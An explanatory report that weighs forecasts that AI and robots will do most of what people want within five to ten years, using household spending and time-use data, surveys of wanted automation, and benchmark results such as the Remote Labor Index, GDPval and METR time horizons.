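# Will the technology to do most of what people want exist within five to ten years?

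## What the claim says and what would make it true

Several prominent technologists believe that machines able to do most of what people want done already exist or will exist within five to ten years. They mean artificial intelligence (AI), software that has learned from large amounts of data to write, plan, recognise images and answer questions, and the robots that such software controls. The claim is about what the technology can do and leaves open whether it will be cheap, whether most people will use it and whether it will make life better. For example, a robot cook could exist by 2036 even if few kitchens had one.

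The best-known supporters of the claim are Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft; Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. Their views differ in scope more than a reader could tell from headlines alone.

### What Gates, Hassabis and Musk said

In February 2025 Jimmy Fallon, host of the American television programme *The Tonight Show*, asked Gates whether the world would still need humans, and Gates said not "for most things". Fore (2025), in *Bill Gates says a 2-day work week is coming*, reported this as a forecast for the next ten years. Going by the longer quotations in Laptop Mag's *Bill Gates says humans will not be needed for "most things"*, Gates forecast something narrower. He applied the ten years to intelligence, saying that good medical advice and good tutoring would become free in that time. He said that making things,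 moving things and growing food would become "basically solved problems" "over time", but gave no date. He also said people would keep some activities for themselves, such as baseball, because nobody would want to watch computers play it.

Hassabis has long reasoned in two steps. McDowell (2026) recounts that when he pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010, the plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The dates he gives are mostly for the first step. *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) reported that he told the magazine *Wired* DeepMind was on track to create artificial general intelligence (AGI) in five to ten years. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most or all intellectual tasks; Burleigh defines it as algorithms just as smart as humans. Hassabis expected AGI to then cure diseases, lengthen lives and find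 new sources of energy, leading to an era of "radical abundance" "if everything goes well". He thought this would begin in 2030, which is a little odd because 2030 was also his earliest date for AGI.

Hassabis's dates have since varied more widely. *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, a summary of a later interview in the newsletter The AI Corner, gives a shorter wait for AGI than before. Fortune (2026) wrote of a 15-year timeline in connection with the larger aim of solving everything else.

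Musk made the broadest claim, in an interview that *The Economist* published on 23 July 2026. In the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he guesses that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that it will then be able to do everything better than people, "apart from being human perhaps". He says the most likely result is an age in which "anyone can have anything they can think of". He invites his audience to check in 2036, and makes an exception for a world war. The Economist's article *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* separates the dates more clearly, with five years for the AI and ten for the robots and the abundance, by which time money would have lost its meaning. In a December 2025 podcast, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Doge, AI, Mars, and the Future of Humanity* (2025), Musk said that if current trends continue, AI and robots will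 be able to do "anything that humans want them to do", but he didn't name a year.

Other forecasts fall well outside the five-to-ten-year range. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, expects AI to automate most work done at a computer within 18 months, according to Herald Business, which also reported Musk's projection of 100 million to 1 billion humanoid robots within five years. Gates told The Verge's podcast *Decoder* on 22 October 2026 that 20 years was "a reasonably safe number" for the transition to an era of abundance, though it could take less time or more, according to EconoTimes' *Gates Says AI Transition to Abundance Could Take About 20 Years*. He had given NBC's *Meet the Press* the same figure in September, according to iProfesional's *Bill Gates anticipa 20 años de adaptación*. Semana's *Bill Gates advierte sobre un “periodo convulso” por la inteligencia artificial* quotes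 his description of that era, in which robots build houses, grow food and perform surgery, and most goods and services need no human labour. All of this depends on society not choosing to slow down drastically or stop.

Gates had never dated the physical half of his forecast before, so giving it 20 years does not seem to be a retreat from ten. He has not grown more cautious about software either. Late in 2026, he told American lawmakers in *My open letter to Congress about AI* that AI would "soon" be substantially better than people at most tasks.

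The forecasts range from 18 months to 20 years, and a good part of that spread comes from people meaning different things by "exist", "most" and "want".

### When does a laundry robot exist?

A technology can exist at any of four stages. It is demonstrated when it has done the job at least once in a test. It is dependable when it does the job nearly every time in ordinary conditions, affordable when it does so at a price most buyers would pay, and widespread when it is in common use.

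A laundry robot has reached the demonstrated stage if it folds one T-shirt on a clear table while independent testers watch. A film of this proves less, because a person may be controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation). In that case, the film shows that the arms and motors exist, but not that the robot can fold a shirt on its own.

To be dependable, the robot has to work in a stranger's bedroom, week after week, with nobody stepping in, and handle a tangled basket that includes inside-out sleeves and a fitted sheet. For socks, "nearly every time" can reasonably mean 95 attempts in 100. That success rate would be unacceptable for surgery, so the required rate has to rise with the harm a failure does.

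A robot that folds laundry well may still cost too much for most households. If a household spends two hours a week folding and values each hour at $15, folding costs it about $1,560 a year. A robot that sells for $20,000 and lasts five years costs $4,000 a year before repairs, so hardly anyone would buy it for folding alone. Even a cheap, good robot would become widespread only after factories had built millions of them and people had decided to let them into their homes.

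The stages usually come in this order, though not always. Early motor cars sold widely while they still broke down a lot.

The forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest, because some of them refer to different stages. Hassabis gives five to ten years for a system that has shown it can match human thinking, which is the demonstrated stage. Gates is describing the widespread stage, since he predicts free medical advice and gives 20 years for a whole economy to reach abundance. Musk's "anyone can have" also refers to the widespread stage, but he expects it in half the time Gates does. Someone could therefore agree with Gates about the 20 years and still think the machines will exist in ten.

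### Most of what?

Whether the claim is true can depend on how we measure "most". There are at least four ways: by the number of tasks, the hours they take, the money people spend on them, or how much they matter to the people who want them.

Suppose a household wants twelve things done this week. Ten are 15-minute computer jobs, such as renewing a prescription or disputing a bill. The other two, running the kitchen and looking after a father with dementia, take 20 hours in total. An AI system that does all ten computer jobs has done 83% of the tasks but only 11% of the hours of work. If the family pays a carer, the system's share of the spending may be smaller still. The family might well most want a drug that would halt the father's illness, which isn't one of the twelve tasks.

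The speakers do not say how they count wants, but their wording suggests different methods. Gates's "most goods and services" is close to a count by spending. Hassabis talks about disease, lifespan and energy, which is a count by importance. Musk's "anything" needs no count, and his version is much easier to refute than the others because a single want that machines cannot meet would disprove it.

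### Four classes of wants

Such wants are not hard to find. It helps to sort wants by what stands in the way of meeting them.

Software alone can meet some wants, such as a finished tax return or a translation of a letter from a foreign landlord. Others, such as a clean bathroom or a hot dinner, need a machine that acts in the physical world. A third group, such as a drug for dementia or a lasting cure for a bad back, needs a discovery that nobody has made yet. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is talking about this third group when he forecasts that AI will compress decades of scientific progress into a few years. Bottlenecks, the steps that limit a whole process however fast the other steps become, also cause the most delay here. AI might propose a drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether patients who take it stay well.

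The last group of wants is for things that are scarce by nature, such as the house with the best view in town or an evening with one particular friend. The house is a positional good, something people value because others have less of it. No machine can give everybody the best view, since it would no longer be the best. Musk's "anyone can have anything they can think of" is therefore false at any level of technology if read literally, though he presumably did not mean it that way. Any version of the claim worth testing has to leave these wants out.

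Many wants fall into more than one class. A new house needs a design (software), construction (physical work) and a plot of land in the right street (scarce by nature), and progress on the design does not make the land less scarce.

People may prefer to leave some jobs to other people. Hassabis told *Wired* that nobody would want a robot nurse, because of the empathy in that kind of care. In the *Decoder* interview, Gates suggested that society might keep art, sport, cooking and childcare for humans even if AI could do them better, according to HotNews.ro's *Bill Gates prezice că urmează 20 de ani agitați*. He calls such work "Human Reserved" jobs, which Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) describes as occupations or tasks that society leaves to people even when machines could perform them.

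If a government reserves a job for people in order to protect employment, the machine that could do it still exists, so the claim can still be true. If a patient wants the company of another human being, no machine can meet that want, however well it changes a dressing. Human time is limited, so this want belongs with those for things that are scarce by nature. A patient who only wants the dressing changed has a physical want. The same job can fall into either class, so one has to ask the patient what they want from it.

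This also shows a weakness in Musk's wording of December 2025. "Anything that humans want them to do" leaves out whatever people prefer to do themselves, so the claim becomes easier to satisfy the less people want machines to do. A fair measure would be the share of everything people want that machines can supply.

### How testers score machines

Most of the evidence on this question comes from tests of AI models, which are the trained programs themselves. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models available at a given date. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to finish a task. For example, a model that only answers questions can tell a traveller which train to take, while an agent can open the railway's website, compare fares, fill in the form and pay.

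A robot model is an AI model trained to do something similar with a body, turning camera images and instructions into robot movements. It receives a picture of the table and the words "fold the shirt", outputs the next small arm movements, receives a new picture, and repeats this until the shirt is folded. An older kind of factory robot repeats fixed motions whatever is in front of it, which works for welding identical car doors but not for folding a basket of laundry.

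The simplest score is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the machine completes the whole task. Partial credit is the share of a task's goals that the machine met. On the same attempts, it is always at least as high as the success rate, and it can be much higher. If a robot folds 20 garments per load and gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, its average partial credit is 95%. Its success rate, the share of loads with every garment properly folded, is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. To get 95% of whole loads right, it would need to fold 99.7% of garments correctly. Both scores are valid, but the success rate measures how often the owner's laundry is done. For paid work there is also the automation rate, the share of paid projects on which judges find an AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

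A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Testers time skilled people on tasks that take from seconds to many hours, give the model the same tasks, and fit a curve to its success rate against the human times. The horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to the stated rate. The model's own working time doesn't count, and it may need ten minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours fails about half of the tasks of that length, so the figure is better evidence of what the model can do than of what people can rely on it to do. The same model's 80% horizon is shorter.

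People project such figures forward using the doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double. If the doubling time stayed at six months, a two-hour horizon would become 32 hours in two years.

### Three versions of the claim

These distinctions split the claim into three versions that evidence could confirm or refute. Suleyman's forecast and Gates's letter to Congress come closest to the weak version. The strong version is the abundance that Musk and Hassabis describe, excluding wants that are impossible to satisfy. None of the three requires the machines to be affordable or widespread, because the claim is only that they will exist. Counting from 2026, the deadlines are 2031 and 2036.

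- Weak: by the end of 2031, AI systems will have completed, at least once under test and to a standard that a competent professional would accept, more than half of the kinds of task that people want done on a computer.
- Middle: by the end of 2036, machines will be able to do more than half of the hours of work that people want done, on computers and in the physical world together, succeeding in at least 95 of 100 attempts in ordinary conditions with nobody stepping in.
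- Strong: by the end of 2036, technology will exist that dependably meets more than half of everything people want, whether one counts by tasks, hours, spending or importance, including wants that need a discovery and leaving out only those that are scarce by nature.

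## Surveys of what people want done

All three versions of the claim depend on what people want, and the most direct way to find out is to ask them. Two teams led from Stanford University have surveyed people, one about everyday activities and the other about paid work. Official figures on how households spend their money and time are less direct evidence but cover much more of life.

### What people would hand to a robot

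In *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the public to choose everyday activities on which to test robots. They gathered candidates from three large surveys of how people spend their days and from the titles of WikiHow articles. They then recruited 1,461 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Respondents scored activities in batches of 50, from 1 to 10, by how much they wanted a robot to do each one for them. The team collected 50 scores for each of 2,090 activities and ranked the activities by average score.

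People most wanted to hand over cleaning. Scrubbing the bathroom floor, washing floors and cleaning the bathtub all scored near the top, while playing games scored near the bottom. Average scores ranged from 1.9 to 9.3, with an overall mean of 5.16, slightly below the middle of the scale.

The 1,000 activities in the finished benchmark are the 909 with the highest scores plus 91 from an earlier version. The 909th of 2,090 is not far above the middle of the ranking, so the benchmark probably includes many activities that people don't much mind doing. Stanford HAI's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics* (2025) announced a robot competition that uses 50 of the 1,000. The organisers hand-picked those 50, so robots' scores in the competition cover a small and unrepresentative part of the list.

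A more serious problem is that the researchers removed some activities before surveying anyone. Each activity had to work in a computer simulation, so they dropped any that involved other people or live animals, took more than a day, or consisted of reading or watching something. Respondents therefore couldn't say whether they wanted a robot to bathe their mother or walk their dog. Fewer than 6% of respondents reported a disability, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that disabled and elderly people, who may have the most to gain from robots, need surveys of their own. The results are good evidence that Americans would like help with cleaning, but weak evidence about most of what they want.

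*Why Automate This?*, by Ray, Pang and colleagues, matched the BEHAVIOR-1K scores to official data on how long Americans spend on each kind of activity and how they feel while doing it. It found no relationship between time spent on an activity and the wish for a robot to do it (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The wish was stronger for activities that made people less happy (−0.36) and for those that caused more pain (0.30). Among household activities, preparing food and drink took the most time and was the one people least wanted to hand over, though they were eager for a robot to wash up afterwards.

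These are modest correlations between categories of activity, and the people who scored the robots were not the people who recorded their time and feelings. Still, the result affects how to count "most". A tally of hours counts an hour of cooking the same as an hour of scrubbing, but people want a machine for scrubbing much more than for cooking.

### What workers would hand to software

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked people a similar question about their own jobs. Between January and May 2025, they surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that can be done on a computer. The workers first considered whether they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their job, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted an AI system to do the task for them completely. Fifty-two AI researchers and engineers rated how well existing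 systems could do the tasks.

The workers' average rating was above 3, the middle of the scale, for 46.1% of the tasks. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6% averaged 2 or less. Tax preparers rated scheduling appointments with clients at 5, the top of the scale, while editors rated writing stories and articles at 1.6. Only 17.1% of tasks in arts, design and media averaged above 3.

Workers' wishes were only weakly related to what the experts thought possible. Of the tasks, 43% were both wanted and feasible, 32% were feasible but unwanted, 13% were wanted but not yet feasible, and 13% were neither. (These shares evidently use a slightly more lenient cut-off for "wanted" than the 46.1% figure.) The experts therefore considered about three quarters of the tasks feasible, but more than two fifths of those were tasks that workers were reluctant to give up.

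The feasibility ratings are experts' opinions from early 2025 about systems that newer ones have since overtaken, and the experts agreed only moderately. Workers' ratings of what they want are also noisy, since even among workers with similar backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the variation. But the four shares barely changed when Shao and colleagues kept only the 238 tasks with the clearest ratings, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single task's score.

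A more fundamental problem with using this survey to test the claim is that it measured whether workers want to give up their tasks, while the people who want those tasks done are usually someone else. Ticket agents gave tracing customers' lost baggage a 1.5, one of the lowest ratings in the survey, but a traveller whose suitcase is lost wants it back and may not care who or what finds it. A low rating from workers may predict resistance to a machine, but it does not remove the customer's want or make the machine harder to build.

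Counting tasks can also mislead about how much of a job software could do. By an earlier and widely used method, language models could help with 44% of massage therapists' tasks, such as planning treatments and keeping records. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these tasks fill only 16% of therapists' working time. Most of their time presumably goes on massage. The 16% is approximate, because it rests partly on a language model's judgements of which tasks take longer, but these tasks are clearly the smaller part of the job.

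### A count by money

Household spending includes rent, medicine and nights out, which neither survey covers. It also has the advantage of showing what people want enough to pay for. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026), the average American household spent $81,905 in 2025.

Counting wants from these figures takes some judgement. The table below leaves out pensions and personal insurance, cash contributions and miscellaneous spending, which total $13,747, because it is hard to tell from these categories what people wanted to have or get done. It sorts the remaining spending, about $68,157, into the four classes of wants by the main obstacle to a machine meeting them.

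| Spending in 2025 | Amount | Class of want |
|---|---:|---|
| Entertainment, education and reading | $5,781 | Software |
| Food, alcohol and tobacco | $11,628 | Physical |
| Transportation | $13,492 | Physical |
| Utilities, furnishings and running the home | $10,164 | Physical |
| Clothing and personal care | $2,996 | Physical |
| Shelter (rent, mortgage interest and so on) | $17,626 | Physical, but disputed |
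| Healthcare | $6,470 | Discovery |

Under these assignments, software alone could meet 8% of wants, weighted by spending, and software and robots together could meet 91%. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that software and robots can do everything in the classes assigned to them, which the technologists' critics doubt. The assignments are also crude. A concert ticket counts as entertainment, though no program can replace the concert, and much healthcare is routine treatment that needs no discovery.

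Shelter is the category most open to dispute, because spending on it pays partly for a sought-after location and partly for the building itself. If all shelter counts as scarce by nature, the share that software and robots could meet falls from 91% to 65%. The right figure is somewhere in between.

The strong version of the claim leaves out scarce wants altogether, so shelter is removed from both the total and the share that machines could meet, and the result is 87%. Anyone who defends this version can therefore concede a great deal about scarcity without weakening their case much, which matters when people argue about which wants to exclude.

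### A count by hours

Americans divide their time very differently from their spending. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) records how they spend an average day, weekends included. Matching the spending table means leaving out sleep (9.03 hours in 2025) and paid work (3.32 hours), which most people do largely to pay for other things. The other main activities add up to 10.75 hours.

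Leisure and sports took 5.16 of those hours. Household activities such as cooking and cleaning took 1.99 hours, eating and drinking 1.21, and washing, dressing and other personal care 0.77. Americans spent another 0.69 hours buying goods and services, 0.49 looking after members of their household and 0.44 on education, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

This estimate assumes that software can meet the wants behind leisure, shopping and education, and that chores, meals and personal care need a robot. It counts looking after family as scarce by nature, since a child at bedtime usually wants a particular parent. The discovery class contains only medical and care services, which took 0.07 hours, or about four minutes, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*. This time is subtracted from the time for buying services. On these assumptions, software's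 share of time is 58%, seven times its share of spending, because entertainment takes up a lot of time and costs little.

This result depends almost entirely on how leisure is counted. PPC Land's *VAB finds video holds 51% of US leisure time*, which reports a trade body's analysis of the same survey, says people spend about half their leisure time watching video, or 2 hours 37 minutes a day. Software can supply a film, but not an afternoon of football with friends, because the person wants to be there playing. If machines can provide none of the leisure, software's share drops to 10%, and the share for software and robots together drops below half. If, of leisure, software can provide only the video, the shares are 34% and 71%.

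| How one counts | Software alone | Software and robots |
|---|---:|---:|
| By spending, with shelter as a physical want | 8% | 91% |
| By spending, with shelter as scarce by nature | 8% | 65% |
| By hours, with leisure as a want for software | 58% | 95% |
| By hours, with leisure as scarce by nature | 10% | 47% |

Changing how wants are counted can therefore change whether machines could meet "most" of them, even if the technology stays the same. A forecaster thinking of films and games and a critic thinking of rent could agree about what every technology can do and still disagree about the claim.

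The middle version of the claim is less sensitive to this because it covers only the hours of work that people want done, which leaves out leisure and meals and brings paid work back in. Paid work, household activities, shopping and looking after family add up to 6.49 hours a day, of which paid work is 51%. Machines that did only the paid work would pass the halfway mark by about five minutes a day, and machines that did all the unpaid work but no paid work would narrowly miss it. In practice, machines would have to do a good deal of both for the middle version to be true.

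Measures of spending and hours record only what people can already buy or do. Nobody buys a cure for dementia, because none exists. Healthcare is 9% of the spending in the table and medical care is under 1% of the hours, yet a family with a dying child would put it above everything else. To weight wants by importance, a survey would have to ask people directly what they would give up for such things, and neither Stanford survey did.

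### Wants that no machine can meet

Economists have long asked how much weight to give to wants for things that are scarce by nature. In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, the British economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, such as food or warmth, which we feel whatever other people have, from relative needs, which we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above other people. He thought that absolute needs could be satisfied, perhaps quite soon, but that relative needs might have no limit, because the standard rises as everyone gets richer.

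Keynes concluded that within a hundred years, barring major wars and large population growth, humanity could solve its economic problem, by which he meant the struggle for subsistence. Musk and Hassabis forecast something close to this by 2030. But Keynes reached his conclusion by setting relative needs aside, as the strong version does.

Fred Hirsch, the economist who coined the term "positional good", argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that such goods become harder to set aside as a country grows richer. A university degree is one example, since it helps a graduate get a good job partly because other applicants lack one. If everybody gets a degree, employers ask for a second, and graduates spend more years studying without moving up the queue for jobs. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everybody stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. An AI tutor that taught every student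 brilliantly would satisfy those who want to understand chemistry, but it could not get them all into the top tenth of the class.

The wish for a human provider is harder to classify, since people may have different reasons for it. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge, found that people were reluctant to use medical care from an AI provider, largely because they believed that a machine would overlook what was unusual about their own case. The reluctance faded when the researchers described the care as personalised, or when the AI supported a doctor who made the decision. These people mostly wanted careful treatment and doubted that a machine would provide it, so a machine shown to provide it could change their minds.

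Workers in the Stanford study gave a similar mix of reasons. When asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work, about 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% did not trust the systems to be accurate or reliable, and 16.3% missed human qualities in them. Workers considered human involvement essential mainly for tasks that depend on dealing with other people. This is only indirect evidence, because they were describing their own work rather than what they want as customers, but it suggests that distrust is a more common objection than the wish for a person as such. A history of reliable performance can overcome distrust but not the wish for a person. For example, people still pay to hear musicians play, although recorded music has been cheap and excellent for decades.

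Defenders of the claim can reply that wants of this kind are a minority, and the spending table gives them some support. Even if people spent money on shelter only to outdo their neighbours, that would be 26% of the spending counted. Most of the rest goes on things like food, transport and heating, which are useful whatever other people have. Some of that spending is also for show, such as the extra paid for an expensive car that is no better at getting its owner to work, but a great deal of it would have to be for show to bring the total past half.

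Today's proportions may not last, because wants grow as people meet them. Keynes expected his grandchildren's generation to work about 15 hours a week. Incomes in the United States have risen roughly as much as he forecast, yet Americans with jobs worked an average of 5.02 hours a day, or 35 hours a week, in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. People with higher incomes don't seem to run out of wants either, since the richest fifth of households spend more than four times as much as the poorest fifth. If machines made food and furniture almost free, people would have more money to bid for the same few houses by the sea, and scarce things would take a larger share of spending.

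This reply is partly right. Long working hours have other explanations, including high rents and employers who will not offer shorter weeks, so they do not prove that wants are endless. Machines can also meet many new wants. A household whose robot keeps the floor clean may next want better dinners, which a robot could also make. Growth in wants counts against the claim only to the extent that the new wants are for scarce things, other people's time or discoveries. People who hear that machines will soon do most of what they want are presumably thinking of what they want now, so the fair test is whether machines in 2036 can do most of what people want in 2026.

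## Tests of AI on work done at a computer

Work at a computer is the easiest to test, because testers can give an AI system the same files and instructions that a person received and compare the results. Several groups have done this with the sort of work that clients and employers pay for. In February 2026, the best models matched or beat professionals on 74% of the tasks in one test and 4% in another, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. Most of that gap comes from differences in the tests' tasks and marking.

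### Freelance projects that clients had paid for

The test with the 4% score was the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from projects that freelancers had already completed on the online marketplace Upwork. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues reported the first results in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025).

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gathered 550 projects from 358 freelancers and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. Each project consists of the client's brief, the files needed to do the work and the freelancer's finished product. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some long ones raise the average to 28.9 hours. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, and another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain"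 for particular instruments.

The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The team left out work that needs physical labour or direct contact with a client, such as tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to judge, such as raising a website's position in search results. Judges also had to be able to see or hear the result, so the test leans towards design, video and audio, as Brand and Burnham point out, and is less relevant to ordinary office work.

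Three trained evaluators separately compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The majority decides, and the share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable marking than it seems, because almost all the early attempts failed, and evaluators who rejected everything would have agreed perfectly.

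The best score has risen quickly:

| Date | Best model or agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---:|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 41.3% |

The two organisations published the first three figures themselves. The last comes second-hand from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, which took it from the ranking of 10 November. On that ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came third with 20.8%. With 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41% by about six percentage points either way, which is too little to explain Fable 5.2's lead.

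Better testing accounts for some of the rise since 2025. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only an hour per project and little suitable software. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each model had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work and sent it back for revision. The extra time and software did not help much by themselves, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and scored only about 4%. The critic helped, but three models tested with it in July scored 6.3%, 8.3% and 15.8%, so much of the improvement probably came from the models.

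In 2025 the successes were mostly sound effects, logos, advertisements, short reports and data retrieval. They were also cheaper projects than average. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of what freelancers had been paid for all of them ($1,720 of $143,991). Scale AI found that 45.6% of failed submissions were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with some failing in both ways. Others had corrupt files, or showed a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

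Later models fail in less obvious ways. In July, Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier models had, but it gave the stone crude, rounded prongs that a jeweller would have rejected. GPT-5.5, also from OpenAI, used an image generator to make a handsome picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was meant to show was crude and misshapen. A client would discover this only by opening the 3D file. AI judges are poor at such checks. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did.

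In July, the models still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time video game. Welingelichte Kringen lists programming and projects with many files that must fit together, such as a building plan, as still failing in November. But its list closely resembles Scale AI's analysis from 2025, so it may not describe Fable 5.2. A model that completes about 99 of the 240 projects can probably do much more than make logos and sound effects.

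### Text tasks from thousands of jobs

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of work and set a lower standard. The researchers, from MIT FutureTech, took the American government's list of the tasks in each occupation and kept those that involve text and on which GPT-4, an older model, estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. They tested 6,648 of these tasks, with one or two concrete examples of each, and five of 41 AI models attempted each example. People with experience of the work then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings.

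The raters scored each answer from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see it. A 7 is "minimally sufficient", meaning the answer meets the task's minimum requirements and the manager could use it without editing it. An 8 is as good as an average worker's answer, and a 9 is better. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

These averages include small and outdated models. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, frontier models produced minimally sufficient work roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, success rates will reach 88–97% by 2030, depending on how long the tasks take. For work as good as an average worker's, they project 85–96%.

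The projection assumes that the failure rate keeps halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Mertens and colleagues regard it as an upper bound, because limits on computing power or slower progress in algorithms could slow the improvement. Even if the projection is right, most of the range is below the 95% that counts as dependable here. The average also doesn't show how the failures are spread. If AI always failed at the same one task in ten and no others, people could learn to do that task themselves, but if it failed at random, they would have to check everything.

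The study covers only the written part of a job. Success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair, where the figure doesn't include physical repairs. The results are good evidence about drafting a letter or a maintenance schedule, but weak evidence about projects that require operating several programs.

### Office assignments

OpenAI's test GDPval is between these two in difficulty. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quotation for a medical equipment company. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. Experts judge whether the AI's work or a professional's is better. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of the time and tied another 14%, which gives the 74% quoted above. About 5% of the tasks have become easier since they were written, because they ask for forecasts of periods that are now over and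 the answers may be online.

OpenAI has since made a longer version, GDPval v2, for internal use. Its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The gain shows that the models are still improving, but not how close they are to a perfect score.

APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in February, 30%. Scores are likely lower than on GDPval because the relevant documents are mixed in with files about other clients and half-finished projects, while GDPval supplies only what the task needs. Task length can't explain the difference, since the APEX-Agents tasks take experts only about two hours. Mercor also revised its tasks to make them harder for AI,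 and an AI model marks the answers against a checklist, so the 30% isn't directly comparable with GDPval's 74%.

The top five models on the Remote Labor Index in November are all newer than these two scores. More recent results on similar work are above 30% but well short of complete success. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

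Most of these tests record a single attempt at each task, which cannot show whether a model is dependable. The firm Artificial Analysis comes closer to measuring this with a test that gives the model each question five times. The questions are about real spreadsheets and financial reports, and one is how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly all five times. Even five correct answers do not prove that a model is dependable on a question, since a model that is right 90% of the time would get five in a row 59% of the time.

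### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known time horizons. Its tasks come from software and related research, and the curve that it fits to each model's results has the form

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log(human time).

The log-odds are zero when success and failure are equally likely, so the 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side equals zero. At the 80% horizon, success is four times as likely as failure. The number *b* measures how quickly a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, so the two horizons are far apart if *b* is small.

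In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR then enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models. METR (2026) reports that the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error, but margins this wide are fairly easy to stay within.

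By May 2026 the new set was also too easy to measure the best model reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. To locate a 50% horizon, testers need enough tasks that the model fails and enough that it completes. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon lies somewhere beyond them, and one or two results can move the estimate by many hours. The model may well be able to do longer tasks, but the test can't measure how much longer.

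METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in an update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, which concern work that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress continued at an exponential pace on some tasks, but the models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

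Those results fit the way developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and learns from its score, works best when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research question, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

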